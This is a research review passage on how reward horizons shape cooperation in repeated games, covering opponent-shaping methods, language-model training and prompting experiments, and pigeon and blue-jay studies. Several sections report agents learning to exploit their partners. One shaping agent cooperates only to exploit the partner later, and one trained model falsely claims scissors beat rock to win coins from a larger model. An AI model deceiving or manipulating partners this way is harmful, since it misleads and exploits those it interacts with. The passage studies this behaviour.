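Harper and colleagues' top-scoring strategies won few matches. The highest scorer outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, while the strategy that always defects outscored about 162 but didn't reach the top fifteen by points. None of the fifteen highest-scoring strategies was among the fifteen with the most wins. Points and wins were both measured over the whole match, so a long scoring period favours reciprocity only if players are scored on their own points rather than their lead over the opponent.

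Rapoport and colleagues found the same conflict in a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, where programs with more points tended to have fewer wins (a rank correlation of −0.45). The tournament format also affected which program won. They divided the fifteen programs from Axelrod's first tournament into three groups of five, in every possible way, and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat, the original winner, won only 11 per cent of these contests, while the original runner-up won 30 per cent.

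Harper and colleagues also trained some strategies to take over a population in which players with higher scores produced more copies. This led to handshaking strategies, which use an opening sequence of moves to recognise their own copies. They can cooperate with those copies but defect against other cooperative players. Two of them were among the strategies with the most match wins.

The ranking changed again when Harper and colleagues reversed 5 per cent of all moves at random to simulate mistakes. A human-designed strategy that tries to distinguish errors from deliberate defections came first, followed by two strategies trained with such mistakes. The error-free tournament's overall leader, which relied on a table of each player's last two moves and the opponent's first two, dropped out of the top fifteen.

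### Opponent shaping: scoring across a partner's learning

Cumulative reward usually covers one game. If the partner learns between games, a move can also affect how the partner plays the next game, but an ordinary learner gets no credit for that effect. Opponent shaping accounts for this effect, either in the cumulative reward or in the calculation of the learner's updates.

LOLA, the method introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, does this by predicting the partner's next update. A simplified donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows how. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability x in every round, and the learner has the usual two probabilities, p after the partner cooperates and q after it defects. In a long undiscounted game, the learner's average payoff per round is

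3x − [q + (p − q)x].

Suppose x, p and q all start at one half. A naive learner assumes that x stays fixed, in which case raising either p or q lowers its payoff at a rate of 0.5, so it reduces both.

The partner is learning as well. One more act of cooperation costs it 1 point and brings it 3(p − q) points in return, so its update changes x to

x + η[3(p − q) − 1],

where η is the size of its learning step. A learner that uses this predicted value of x finds that raising p changes its payoff at a rate of 10η − 0.5, while raising q changes it at a rate of −10η − 0.5. If η = 0.1, these rates are +0.5 and −1.5. The learner therefore raises p and lowers q, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. If η is below 0.05, it still lowers p, because the partner learns too slowly for one update to repay the cost.

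LOLA applies this idea to complete policies. Zhou, Hong and Kao explain in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) that methods of this kind have reached cooperation in simple dilemmas. LOLA needs access to either the partner's policy or the calculations behind its updates. It performed much worse when it had to estimate the partner's policy from observed moves.

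### One cycle of Model-Free Opponent Shaping

Model-Free Opponent Shaping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the partner learn and counts the payoffs that follow, without needing to predict the partner's update. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as treating a sequence of games as one long "meta-episode".

1. The trainer resets the partner to its starting policy.
2. The shaping agent and the partner play a complete repeated game.
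3. The partner updates its policy to improve its own score.
4. The two play again, and the partner updates again. This continues for a set number of games.
5. The trainer adds up the shaping agent's payoffs from all the games and uses the total to improve its policy. The trainer then resets the partner and starts a new cycle.

The same simplified partner shows how the longer score can reverse a decision. Suppose each game has 100 rounds and the partner starts with x = 0.5 and η = 0.1. If the shaping agent always defects, the partner lowers x by 0.1 after each game. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the partner raises x by 0.2 until it reaches 1. Ignoring the small effect of the opening move, the agent's points are:

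| Shaping agent's strategy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 150 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 450 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 140 | 180 | 200 | 200 | 820 |

Always defecting earns more in the first game and is still ahead after two, 270 points to 240. After three games, tit-for-tat is ahead, 420 to 360.

A shaping agent that knows game five is the last can do even better by playing tit-for-tat for four games and then defecting in every round of the fifth. It earns 300 points in the last game and 920 in total. The partner would learn to defect afterwards, but scoring ends before that happens. Scoring over more games can therefore teach an agent to reciprocate in order to prepare its partner for exploitation. Zhou and colleagues say the purpose of these meta-episodes is to learn how to exploit a partner's learning.

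The method also needs a partner that the trainer can reset repeatedly, which is possible in a simulation but normally not with an independent opponent. Each cycle contains many complete games but yields only one total reward for the shaping agent, so training can require a very large number of games.

Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation. Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how much the partner's moves have helped or harmed them, minus how much their own moves have helped or harmed the partner. At each move, a Reciprocator receives an extra reward equal to the balance multiplied by the move's effect on the partner. For example, a move that raises the partner's expected payoff by 3 earns 6 extra points if the balance is +2 and loses 6 if it is −2.

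Zhou and colleagues report that Reciprocators led ordinary self-interested learners to behave in ways that benefited both players. Because Reciprocators get an extra reward for reciprocity itself, this doesn't show that an agent would discover reciprocity from its own game payoffs.

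## Experiments with language models

Unlike the small programs in the simulations, a language model starts a repeated game with habits from earlier training. Its training text included the prisoner's dilemma, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful, so it may cooperate before it has earned any points. Some experimenters train the model further on the points it earns. Others leave the model unchanged, describe the horizon in its instructions, and observe how it plays.

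### Training on discounted totals

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether cooperative habits survive training on cumulative reward. Open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in self-play, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The instructions called the two moves A and B and never named the game, to keep the models from recalling advice about it. Training credited each move with its reward-to-go, discounted at γ = 0.9.

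Every model started above 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection, and drifted down to that level during training. At γ = 0.9, ten rounds of mutual cooperation are worth 19.5 points to each player and ten rounds of mutual defection only 6.5, so each model ended up with a third of the score it would have had under mutual cooperation. The discount factor was well above 2/3, the threshold for cooperating with tit-for-tat, but in self-play a model plays a copy of itself, and cooperating raises its score only if the copy's moves depend strongly enough on its own. The drift to mutual defection matches the mathematical prediction for two naive learners whose moves depend too little on each other's.

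The known length of the game doesn't seem to be the cause, because Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length.

They got the same result in two bargaining games, which also lasted ten rounds. In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, both players see all the values, and each states how many of each kind it wants. If the claims exceed the supply, the players get shares in proportion to their claims. Cooperating means leaving an item to the player who values it more. In Trust-and-Split, the players divide coins, and each secretly draws rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other player. The players exchange messages before making their claims, and both see the hands and claims afterwards.

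Under standard training, the models learned to claim everything in both games. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands to each other truthfully but still claimed all the coins.

### The group baseline

The training used no critic. It compared each game with other games from the same group, as follows.

1. The trainer sets up several starting conditions and fixes all the random draws in each, such as the hands that the players will get.
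2. The models play a number of complete games from each starting condition. These games form a group.
3. For every round of every game, the trainer calculates the discounted reward-to-go.
4. From this it subtracts the average reward-to-go in the same round of the other games in the group. The result is the advantage of the move.

Suppose the four games in a group have rewards-to-go of 12, 9, 9 and 6 from round three. Each game's baseline is the average of the other three, which is 8 for the first game, 9 for the middle two and 10 for the last. The moves therefore have advantages of +4, 0, 0 and −4. Because the trainer leaves the game it is scoring out of the average, the baseline doesn't depend on the move, and subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

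Because the games in a group share their random draws, a player can't get a high advantage just by drawing a good hand. The prisoner's dilemma has no such draws, so grouping makes no difference there. In Trust-and-Split, removing grouping from the full training method described below lowered the average reward from 41.3 to 27.0.

A more precise baseline would replay the game several times from each point in each conversation. Piche and colleagues rejected this because every game soon has its own history, so the replays would take too much computation. The method that takes less computation mixes games that have already gone in different directions, which is the weakness Wang and colleagues saw in group averages.

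### The Advantage Alignment term

Piche and colleagues then added a term to the credit for each move. It comes from Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that Duque and colleagues developed for small neural networks. LOLA, the earlier method, is impractical for language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment needs only the advantages that the trainer has already calculated. The credit for a move in round t becomes

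A(t) + β·γ·B(t)·H(t)

where A(t) is the agent's own advantage, B(t) is its partner's advantage in the same round, and β sets the strength of the new term. H(t) sums up how well the agent has done so far. It adds the agent's advantages from earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones:

H(t) = γ·A(t−1) + γ²·A(t−2) + …

Take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, and that defecting has the opposite advantages. The size of the new term is then 0.45 × 3 × H. With H at +2 or −2, the credits are:

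| How the agent has done so far (H) | Move | Own advantage | New term | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well (+2) | Cooperate | −1 | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| Well (+2) | Defect | +1 | −2.7 | −1.7 |
| Badly (−2) | Cooperate | −1 | −2.7 | −3.7 |
| Badly (−2) | Defect | +1 | +2.7 | +3.7 |

Without the new term, defection gets more credit in both situations. With it, when the agent has been doing well, training favours helping the partner, and when the agent has been doing badly, training favours hurting the partner. Since an agent mostly does badly when its partner defects, this pushes it towards reciprocity.

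The method's derivation assumes that the more a move is worth to the partner, the more often the partner chooses it. An agent that makes cooperation valuable to such a partner will get more cooperation. The trainer must know both players' payoffs to calculate the term during training, but the finished agent acts only on what any player would see.

If β, which sets the strength of the new term, is too small, the models still learn to defect. If it is too large, the term outweighs the agent's own score, and the agent can be rewarded for doing badly itself, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably led away from defection in each game.

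They also changed self-play so that in half of the games, on average, the agent played with an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. The table shows the average reward per round with the full method and with each part removed, over three training runs.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
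| Without grouping | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained with the term cooperated almost completely, while those trained without it defected completely. Both used a discount factor of 0.9, so a long horizon was not enough by itself to produce cooperation. Training against earlier versions was not enough either, since the models in the last row also did that.

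This comparison doesn't show what would happen at γ = 0, or whether a model can discover reciprocity from its own points alone. The term is meant to serve the agent's own long-term interest, but it uses the partner's advantages and directly credits a pattern close to reciprocity, much like the extra reward that Zhou and colleagues gave their Reciprocators.

### How the trained agents treated other partners

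Piche and colleagues tested the agents with scripted partners as well as with copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with a partner that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too, so their cooperation depended on what the partner did. In one recorded game, the agent acted as tit-for-tat would. It punished a defection in round three and cooperated again in round four, after its partner had resumed cooperating.

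A scripted partner for Trust-and-Split would have to hold a conversation, so the experimenters trained their test partners instead. Standard training produced greedy agents. To get cooperative ones, the experimenters used the same algorithm but rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs. The figures below are average rewards per round over eight training runs.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
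|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Standard | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Standard | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did best when paired with each other, earning almost the maximum possible in the game. But they had learned to cooperate regardless of what their partner did, so with a greedy partner they earned less than greedy agents earn with each other. An agent whose score includes its partner's gains has little reason to punish a partner that takes too much.

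The agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost only slightly to greedy partners. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, which is the best reply to a partner that never retaliates. In Split No-Comm, for example, they earned 134 points to their partner's 103.

Piche and colleagues report that two of their eight runs ended in greedy play, although the number varied between games and only one run failed in the prisoner's dilemma. The failures seem to have started when the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words during play came to differ from those used in the training updates. The updates then got worse, and the models began to drift in their language and break the required answer format. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from one family of models, Qwen 2.5.

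### One learner with a fixed partner

In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained only one model with a fixed partner, which removes the problem of two players changing at once. They used standard training on the model's own discounted rewards in Trust-and-Split.

The learner began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to use little reasoning, after about 50 training steps with it as a partner. Some of its methods were crude. For example, when it held scissors and its partner held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should ask for fewer, and the larger model accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the learner ended up exploiting its partner in a similar way.

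When the partner was a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner came to cooperate. It couldn't earn more by being greedy, because its partner punished greed and cooperated again once the learner did. The experimenters repeated this with eight training runs.

In both cases, the learner counted only its own payoffs and received the same kind of training. Its partner's strategy determined whether it learned to exploit or to cooperate, which agrees with the analysis of best replies. Under the rules for dividing the coins, asking for all of them always brings a larger share in the current round than asking for fewer. A learner with per-round reward should therefore be greedy with either partner. Piche and colleagues didn't train one, so this remains a prediction.

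### Scoring across a partner's updates

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) measured the score over several games instead of one. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each game had 20 rounds, and the model answered with a single token, "C" or "D", without writing any reasoning.

In the baseline experiment, two naive learners trained together. Each learner saw the rules and the outcome of the previous round, and updated itself after every game to increase its undiscounted total reward (γ = 1). With these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player yields a higher total than defecting whenever γ is above 1/3. Both learners still ended up defecting in all five training runs, earning 1.00 point each per round. Since they saw only the previous round, they could hardly have learned to defect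 only in the final round.

Next, the experimenters replaced one learner with a shaping agent, using ShapeLLM, their version of Model-Free Opponent Shaping. Each cycle covered five games, so the agent's score was its total over 100 rounds. The agent's prompt included a running count of each outcome since the first game, from which it could infer how the learner was changing.

After training, the shaping agent averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. The highest possible payoff was 4, so the agent was defecting against a cooperating partner almost all the time. Early in training it cooperated frequently, then cut back sharply to a level that kept the partner cooperating. It stayed at that level for a while, then gradually stopped cooperating.

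The partner, still a naive learner, would have earned at least 1 point a round by defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these payoffs in 100 games that each pair played after training, so the figures don't show how long the exploitation would have lasted if the partner had kept learning.

To check whether the running count alone could explain the advantage, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current game, without extending the number of rounds its score covered. Both players again ended at 1.00. The researchers also varied how often the partner cooperated before training, from about 25 to about 75 per cent of the time, and the shaping agent still averaged at least 3.95. The result was less extreme, 3.50 points to 0.53, when they presented the payoffs as a table in the prompt.

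Scoring the agent over a longer period thus taught it to influence its partner, and with these payoffs it used that influence to exploit the partner. The experimenters got mutual cooperation by raising the shaping agent's own payoff for that outcome from 3 to 6. The agent then averaged 5.88 points and its partner 2.86, while the baseline for this version still ended in mutual defection. They had first tried rewarding the shaping agent with the sum of both payoffs, but this favoured cooperation by the shaping agent and defection by its partner. Summed rewards had made Piche and colleagues' agents exploitable in the same way.

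In a repeated stag hunt, by contrast, the shaping agent reached mutual cooperation without any change to its payoffs. Each player does best in this game if both cooperate, so the agent had nothing to gain from exploiting its partner. Two naive learners failed to reach mutual cooperation in 90 per cent of runs and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaping agent, both players averaged 3.96 points.

### The comparison that is missing

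A limited search found no experiment that trains the same language model on per-round and on cumulative reward in the same repeated game. Piche and colleagues used discounted totals throughout, and Garcia Segura and colleagues compared a score for one game with a score for five.

In their work on moral alignment, Tennant and colleagues also trained language-model agents with rewards in games of this kind. According to *MoralReason* (2025), they expressed several moral frameworks, including utilitarian and deontological ones, as different reward functions. This description doesn't specify whether a reward covered one round or many. Either way, the comparison is between moral frameworks, so it can't isolate the effect of the horizon.

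The missing experiment would probably reveal little in self-play, because models already end in mutual defection at γ = 0.9 and a model trained at γ = 0 could hardly cooperate less. A fixed tit-for-tat partner would give a clearer result, because in theory the model should cooperate at γ = 0.9 and defect at γ = 0. But the best reply to tit-for-tat at γ = 0.9 is to cooperate unconditionally, so this would test for cooperation but not reciprocity. To see whether training on cumulative reward leads to reciprocity, an experimenter could train the model against a grim-trigger partner that sometimes makes mistakes, so that the model can explore, and then test it with a partner that moves at random.

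### Describing the horizon in a prompt

Telling a model about the horizon takes much less compute than training it on one. An experimenter can state in the prompt that only the total score matters, that future points are worth less, or that the game will probably continue. The model then has to work out what this implies for its next move.

An experiment that states a goal in the prompt tests how a model applies that goal. The points the model earns don't change its parameters, so any change in its play comes from abilities and habits it already had. Training on a reward does change the parameters, making high-scoring moves more frequent even if the model has no description or understanding of the horizon. A prompt can also hint at what the experimenter would like to see. A model that cooperates after reading about the long term may have calculated that cooperation would earn more points,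 or may associate the phrase with cooperation.

A strategy that a model can follow on request may also be less robust than one it has learned. Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained exactly how to play it in each game. The model roughly followed the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't achieve robust cooperation in the two bargaining games. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment mostly achieved robust cooperation in those two games.

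### A reminder about the total score

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-sentence reminder to the model that maximising the payoff of a single round might not lead to the highest total over the game. The game lasted 30 rounds, a length known to the models, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Their partners were four fixed programs. Two were extortionate, meaning they cooperated only some of the time even with a cooperative player, and two were generous, meaning they sometimes forgave defections. The first two columns below give each partner's chance of cooperating given the model's last move, which varies slightly with the partner's own last move. The other two, calculated from these chances, show what a player would average in a long game.

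| Partner | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0.54–0.69 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Mild extortion | 0.79–0.86 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Mild generosity | 1 | 0.08–0.15 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 0.18–0.36 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Jung and colleagues measured how much more often a model cooperated with the generous partners than with the extortionate ones. For Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, the difference was 0.53 without the reminder and 0.80 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't, the reminder barely changed the difference, from −0.12 to −0.10. One of the study's summary tables makes the effect look larger because it compares Qwen's 0.80 with an average of 0.29 for Qwen and two other reasoning models that never received the reminder.

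The standard instructions already told the models to maximise their total score, so the reminder changed only how Qwen pursued that goal. In one game without the reminder, Qwen wrote that if its partner cooperated with probability p, cooperating was worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1. It therefore chose to defect. This calculation is correct for a single round and suits per-round reward, but the goal was a high total over the whole game.

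Qwen was strongly reciprocal with or without the reminder. Jung and colleagues measured how much more often it cooperated after mutual cooperation than after its partner had exploited it, and the difference was 0.93 without the reminder and 0.91 with it. The reminder didn't make Qwen more responsive to individual defections, but Qwen kept cooperating with the generous partners for longer when it had the reminder.

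A larger gap between the two kinds of partner also does not prove that the model was maximising its total. In the table, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against all four partners, including the two extortionate ones. Qwen's cooperation with those two collapsed quickly with or without the reminder, so it earned fewer points. A player maximising only its own total would have kept cooperating despite the extortion. Refusing to be exploited is a common human response, and Jung and colleagues designed their measure to capture it.

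The reminder had a similar effect in groups of five, where agents played each other in pairs without knowing who their partner was. Two of the five had instructions to cooperate persistently. With the reminder, Qwen cooperated more and first defected later in the game. The effect on Llama was weaker and less consistent.

### Stated discount factors

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, varied the discount factor γ. Their models played a donation game in which no two players met more than once, so any reciprocity had to be indirect. In some games, the recipient could send a public message about the donor, called gossip. They prove that in the endless version of the game, gossip makes a cooperative equilibrium possible when γ is at least c/b. Without gossip, always defecting is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however high γ is.

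At γ = 0.99, the four models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never cooperated without gossip, but cooperated in 69 to 100 per cent of rounds with it. The four chat models were less consistent. Two cooperated in 8 and 36 per cent of rounds without gossip, although the theory gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate in that case. A long horizon therefore did not lead the reasoning models to cooperate unless they also had information about how others had behaved.

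Zhu and colleagues also compared different values of the discount factor γ in games with gossip. Cooperation generally increased with γ, most clearly among the reasoning models. In the notes they wrote while deciding, some models explicitly included the discount factor when weighing the cost of a donation against the later value of a good reputation. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models still cooperated often.

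These results match the theory closely, but the models may have been applying theory they had read about, using the stated discount factor much as they would use a number in a textbook exercise. The experiment shows that they can apply a horizon to a social dilemma, but it can't show whether a model that had never read about discounting would learn the same behaviour from discounted rewards.

### Stated and hidden endings

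The chance that a game continues has a less regular effect. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a repeated trust game in which models could cooperate with a partner or betray it. Most models earned their highest average payoff per round when the continuation probability was about 0.925, which corresponds to games of about 13 rounds. Cooperation was also close to its maximum at that probability. At higher probabilities, some models did better and others worse.

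A longer expected game never weakens the incentive to cooperate for a player that maximises its total reward against tit-for-tat. The decline in cooperation in some models therefore suggests that they weren't simply calculating the value of future rounds. Longer games also give a model more history to read and more opportunities for retaliation, so changing the continuation probability can change more than the expected number of future rounds.

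Players' knowledge of when a game ends matters as much as when it actually ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game had 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The models, which could also exchange messages, cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time and kept cooperating through round 15. The paper's first version described this as a departure from backward induction, but the second version corrected the claim because the models didn't know which round was the last.

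### A long horizon with different amounts of memory

In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues kept the stated horizon long and varied how many previous rounds the models could see, from none to 80. They told the models that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, and asked them to aim for long-term cumulative reward. Seven models played four social dilemmas with copies of themselves, in games of up to 500 rounds.

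The models tended to defect when they had no memory of earlier rounds. A few rounds of history usually raised cooperation, as expected if reciprocity depends on seeing what the partner did. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when given two rounds of history and 21 per cent when given 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more throughout.

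An early defection and the retaliation it provokes remain visible for many rounds in a long history. To test whether this content caused the decline, Liu and colleagues replaced the real record with an invented one in which the players had cooperated, keeping the prompt the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so prompt length alone can't explain the decline. Asking the models to answer without first writing out their reasoning also reduced the decline in many cases.

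The models' written reasoning contained fewer references to the future as the history grew longer. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation rose after this training by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, three of which were not used in training.

In this training, the model imitated examples and received no reward for points, so the experiment doesn't test either per-round or cumulative reward. The experimenters selected the examples for their reasoning, whatever move followed, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned partly to look ahead and partly just to cooperate. After training, it cooperated almost all the time in three of the games, which doesn't show whether it would still retaliate against a partner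 that defected.

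## Laboratory experiments with animals and people

A researcher can set a program's discount factor γ to any value, but animals and people already have their own ways of valuing the future. Experimenters therefore use indirect methods to change how much a later payoff is worth at the moment of choice. They vary when the food arrives in experiments with animals, and which rounds earn money or how the game ends in experiments with people.

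### Pigeons that defect against tit-for-tat

In *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon*, Green, Price and Hamburger (1995) had pigeons play the repeated game by pecking one of two coloured keys. A computer opponent either chose at random or played tit-for-tat. The birds generally defected against both. Against tit-for-tat, this earned them about a third of the food that steady cooperation would have brought.

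The experimenters varied the food payoffs to test simpler explanations. They found that the birds responded to differences in the amount of food and to what the current trial offered, and weren't just avoiding the move that could leave them with nothing. Green and colleagues concluded that pigeons discount later food so steeply that they choose based on the current trial alone, much like a learner with γ close to 0.

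These tests don't rule out a failure of credit assignment. A pigeon that never learned that its peck determined the computer's next choice would also defect, however patient it was, as a Q-learner without memory does. To test whether discounting is the cause, an experimenter has to change how much the animal discounts while keeping the rest of the game the same.

### Blue jays with immediate and accumulated food

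Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had eight pairs of captive blue jays play the game, with only one bird in each pair choosing freely. The two birds waited on rear perches in neighbouring compartments until lights came on at the front. The free bird then hopped to an inner perch to cooperate or an outer perch to defect. The computer lit only one of its partner's front perches, and the partner had learned to hop to the lit one, so the experimenters controlled its strategy. In half of the treatments the partner played tit-for-tat, and in the other half it always defected.

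The free bird got 6 pellets for defecting on a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and none for cooperating with a defector. The partner got 2 pellets whatever happened, so it had no reason to prefer either perch.

The pellets fell into a transparent box with a flap at the bottom. In the treatments without accumulation, the flap opened after every play. In the others it opened after every fourth play, so the bird could see the food it had earned but couldn't eat it until then. In all treatments, plays came in clumps of four, with 5 seconds between plays and 345 seconds before the next clump.

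Stephens and colleagues changed how the food was delivered, but each combination of moves earned the same number of pellets with and without accumulation. A program that discounts by the round would therefore value each move the same in both cases. But an animal discounts by elapsed time, so the delivery can affect which move is worth more to it.

Whatever the partner does, cooperating earns the bird 2 fewer pellets than defecting in the current play. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating also earns the bird 4 more pellets in the next play. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if a pellet from the next play is worth more than half as much as a pellet from this one. Stephens and colleagues cite estimates that the first second of delay can halve the value of food to an animal. Without accumulation, the next play's food comes at least 5 seconds later, so a bird that discounts this steeply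 should defect.

With accumulation, the food from all four plays arrives together. If the bird cooperates in one of the first three plays, the 2 pellets it gives up and the 4 it gains would arrive together, so cooperating is worth more to the bird however steeply it discounts delayed food. Only the gain from cooperating in the fourth play is still delayed, because it arrives with the next clump's food about six minutes later. Accumulation therefore gives an impatient bird nearly the same incentives as a program that adds up the payoffs of four rounds.

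### What the jays did

Before each treatment, the experimenters taught the free bird to cooperate by giving it 2 or 4 pellets for cooperating and none for defecting. This training lasted at least three days and continued until the bird had cooperated in at least 80 per cent of its choices on two consecutive days. The payoffs then changed to those of the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 free choices, which took five to seven days. In the first eight plays of every block of 40, the experimenters offered the bird only one of the two perches, so that it had to keep sampling both moves. Each bird went through all four treatments in random order.

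| | Food after every play | Food after four plays |
|---|---|---|
| Partner always defects | Cooperation fell towards zero | Cooperation fell towards zero |
| Partner plays tit-for-tat | Three birds kept cooperating, five drifted towards defection | Cooperation stayed high, and all eight birds were still cooperating at elevated levels at the end |

Cooperation stayed high only when the food accumulated and the partner reciprocated. This agrees with the mathematical result that a learner keeps cooperating only if its partner responds to its choices and it gives enough weight to later payoffs.

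The statistical support is moderate, and the conclusion rests on differences in how cooperation declined among eight birds. Stephens and colleagues divided the 1,000 choices into thirds and tested whether accumulation and the partner's strategy jointly affected how cooperation changed over time. This three-way interaction was significant (F = 4.31, p = 0.03). Accumulation had no clear effect averaged over both partners and all three periods (p = 0.08), and its interaction with the partner's strategy was far from significant when they left time out (p = 0.54).

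The birds had also learned to cooperate before the dilemma began, so the experiment tests whether they keep cooperating. That is easier than discovering cooperation when starting from mutual defection.

### Whether the jays reciprocated

Stephens and colleagues calculated how often the birds cooperated after each outcome of the previous play. The figures below come from the treatments with a tit-for-tat partner.

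| | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the bird defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food after four plays | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Food after every play | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If these probabilities stayed constant, a bird would cooperate in about 64 per cent of plays with accumulation and 41 per cent without. Most of the difference comes from the last two columns. With accumulation, birds were much more likely to return to cooperation after defecting. They were also very forgiving, cooperating about half the time or more after a partner had exploited them, whereas tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift would both always defect in that situation.

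In both rows, the birds cooperated more after their partner had cooperated than after it had defected. This could be weak reciprocity, but a tit-for-tat partner's last move copies the bird's own move one play earlier. The four columns therefore sort the plays by the bird's own last two moves, so any persistence in its behaviour will look like a response to the partner.

Differences between birds would have the same effect. Suppose that half the birds cooperate in 90 per cent of plays and half in 30 per cent, and that all of them ignore their partners. Their pooled rate of cooperation is then 0.84 after mutual cooperation, 0.48 after either mixed outcome, and 0.31 after mutual defection. The real birds show the same ordering, with similar values for the two mixed outcomes. The jays' cooperation declined when their partner always defected, which shows that they adjusted to the food they were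 getting, but they could have done this without responding to individual moves. A partner that moved at random would have provided a better test of whether they responded to those moves.

### The effect of playing in clumps

The first test of accumulation was a simpler experiment without a partner. Six jays chose between one pellet after 5, 15 or 30 seconds and three pellets after 45 or 75 seconds. The full report of this work, *Effects of temporal clumping and payoff accumulation on impulsiveness and cooperation* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2006), compares choices in clumps of four with choices spaced 90 seconds apart.

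The birds were most impatient when their choices came in clumps and the food arrived after each choice. They were about equally patient in the other three conditions. Accumulation therefore made them more patient when choices were clumped but made no difference when choices were evenly spaced. Clumping apparently made the birds more impulsive, and accumulation removed that effect. No condition produced a strong preference for the larger, later reward.

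This complicates the comparison in the repeated game, where every treatment presented plays in clumps. The 2002 paper calls the condition without accumulation normal discounting, but the same schedule made jays unusually impatient in the simpler experiment. No treatment tested how long the jays would cooperate if the plays were evenly spaced.

Stephens and colleagues also examined how cooperation varied with a play's position in its clump. In the first play, the birds cooperated about equally often with and without accumulation. Cooperation then dropped in both conditions, but much more without accumulation. Nearly all of the difference between the conditions therefore came from the second, third and fourth plays.

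Discounting by clock time doesn't predict this pattern. Without accumulation, the reward for cooperating comes 5 seconds later in each of the first three plays, so cooperation should be similar across those plays. With accumulation, cooperation should drop in the fourth play, when the reward is minutes away, but the experimenters found no significant drop at any position. The effect also didn't differ significantly between the two partners, although accumulation should matter only with tit-for-tat.

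Stephens and colleagues suggest two explanations but find neither convincing. The birds may have lost track of the game during the long pause and gone back to cooperating, the move they had practised most. Or they may have treated each clump as a game with a known end. The first explanation fits poorly with a partner that always defects, since there is little to lose track of. The second would predict a more gradual decline. Delivery clearly affected the birds' behaviour, but the experiments do not show how much of this effect came from discounting.

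### Paying people for one round

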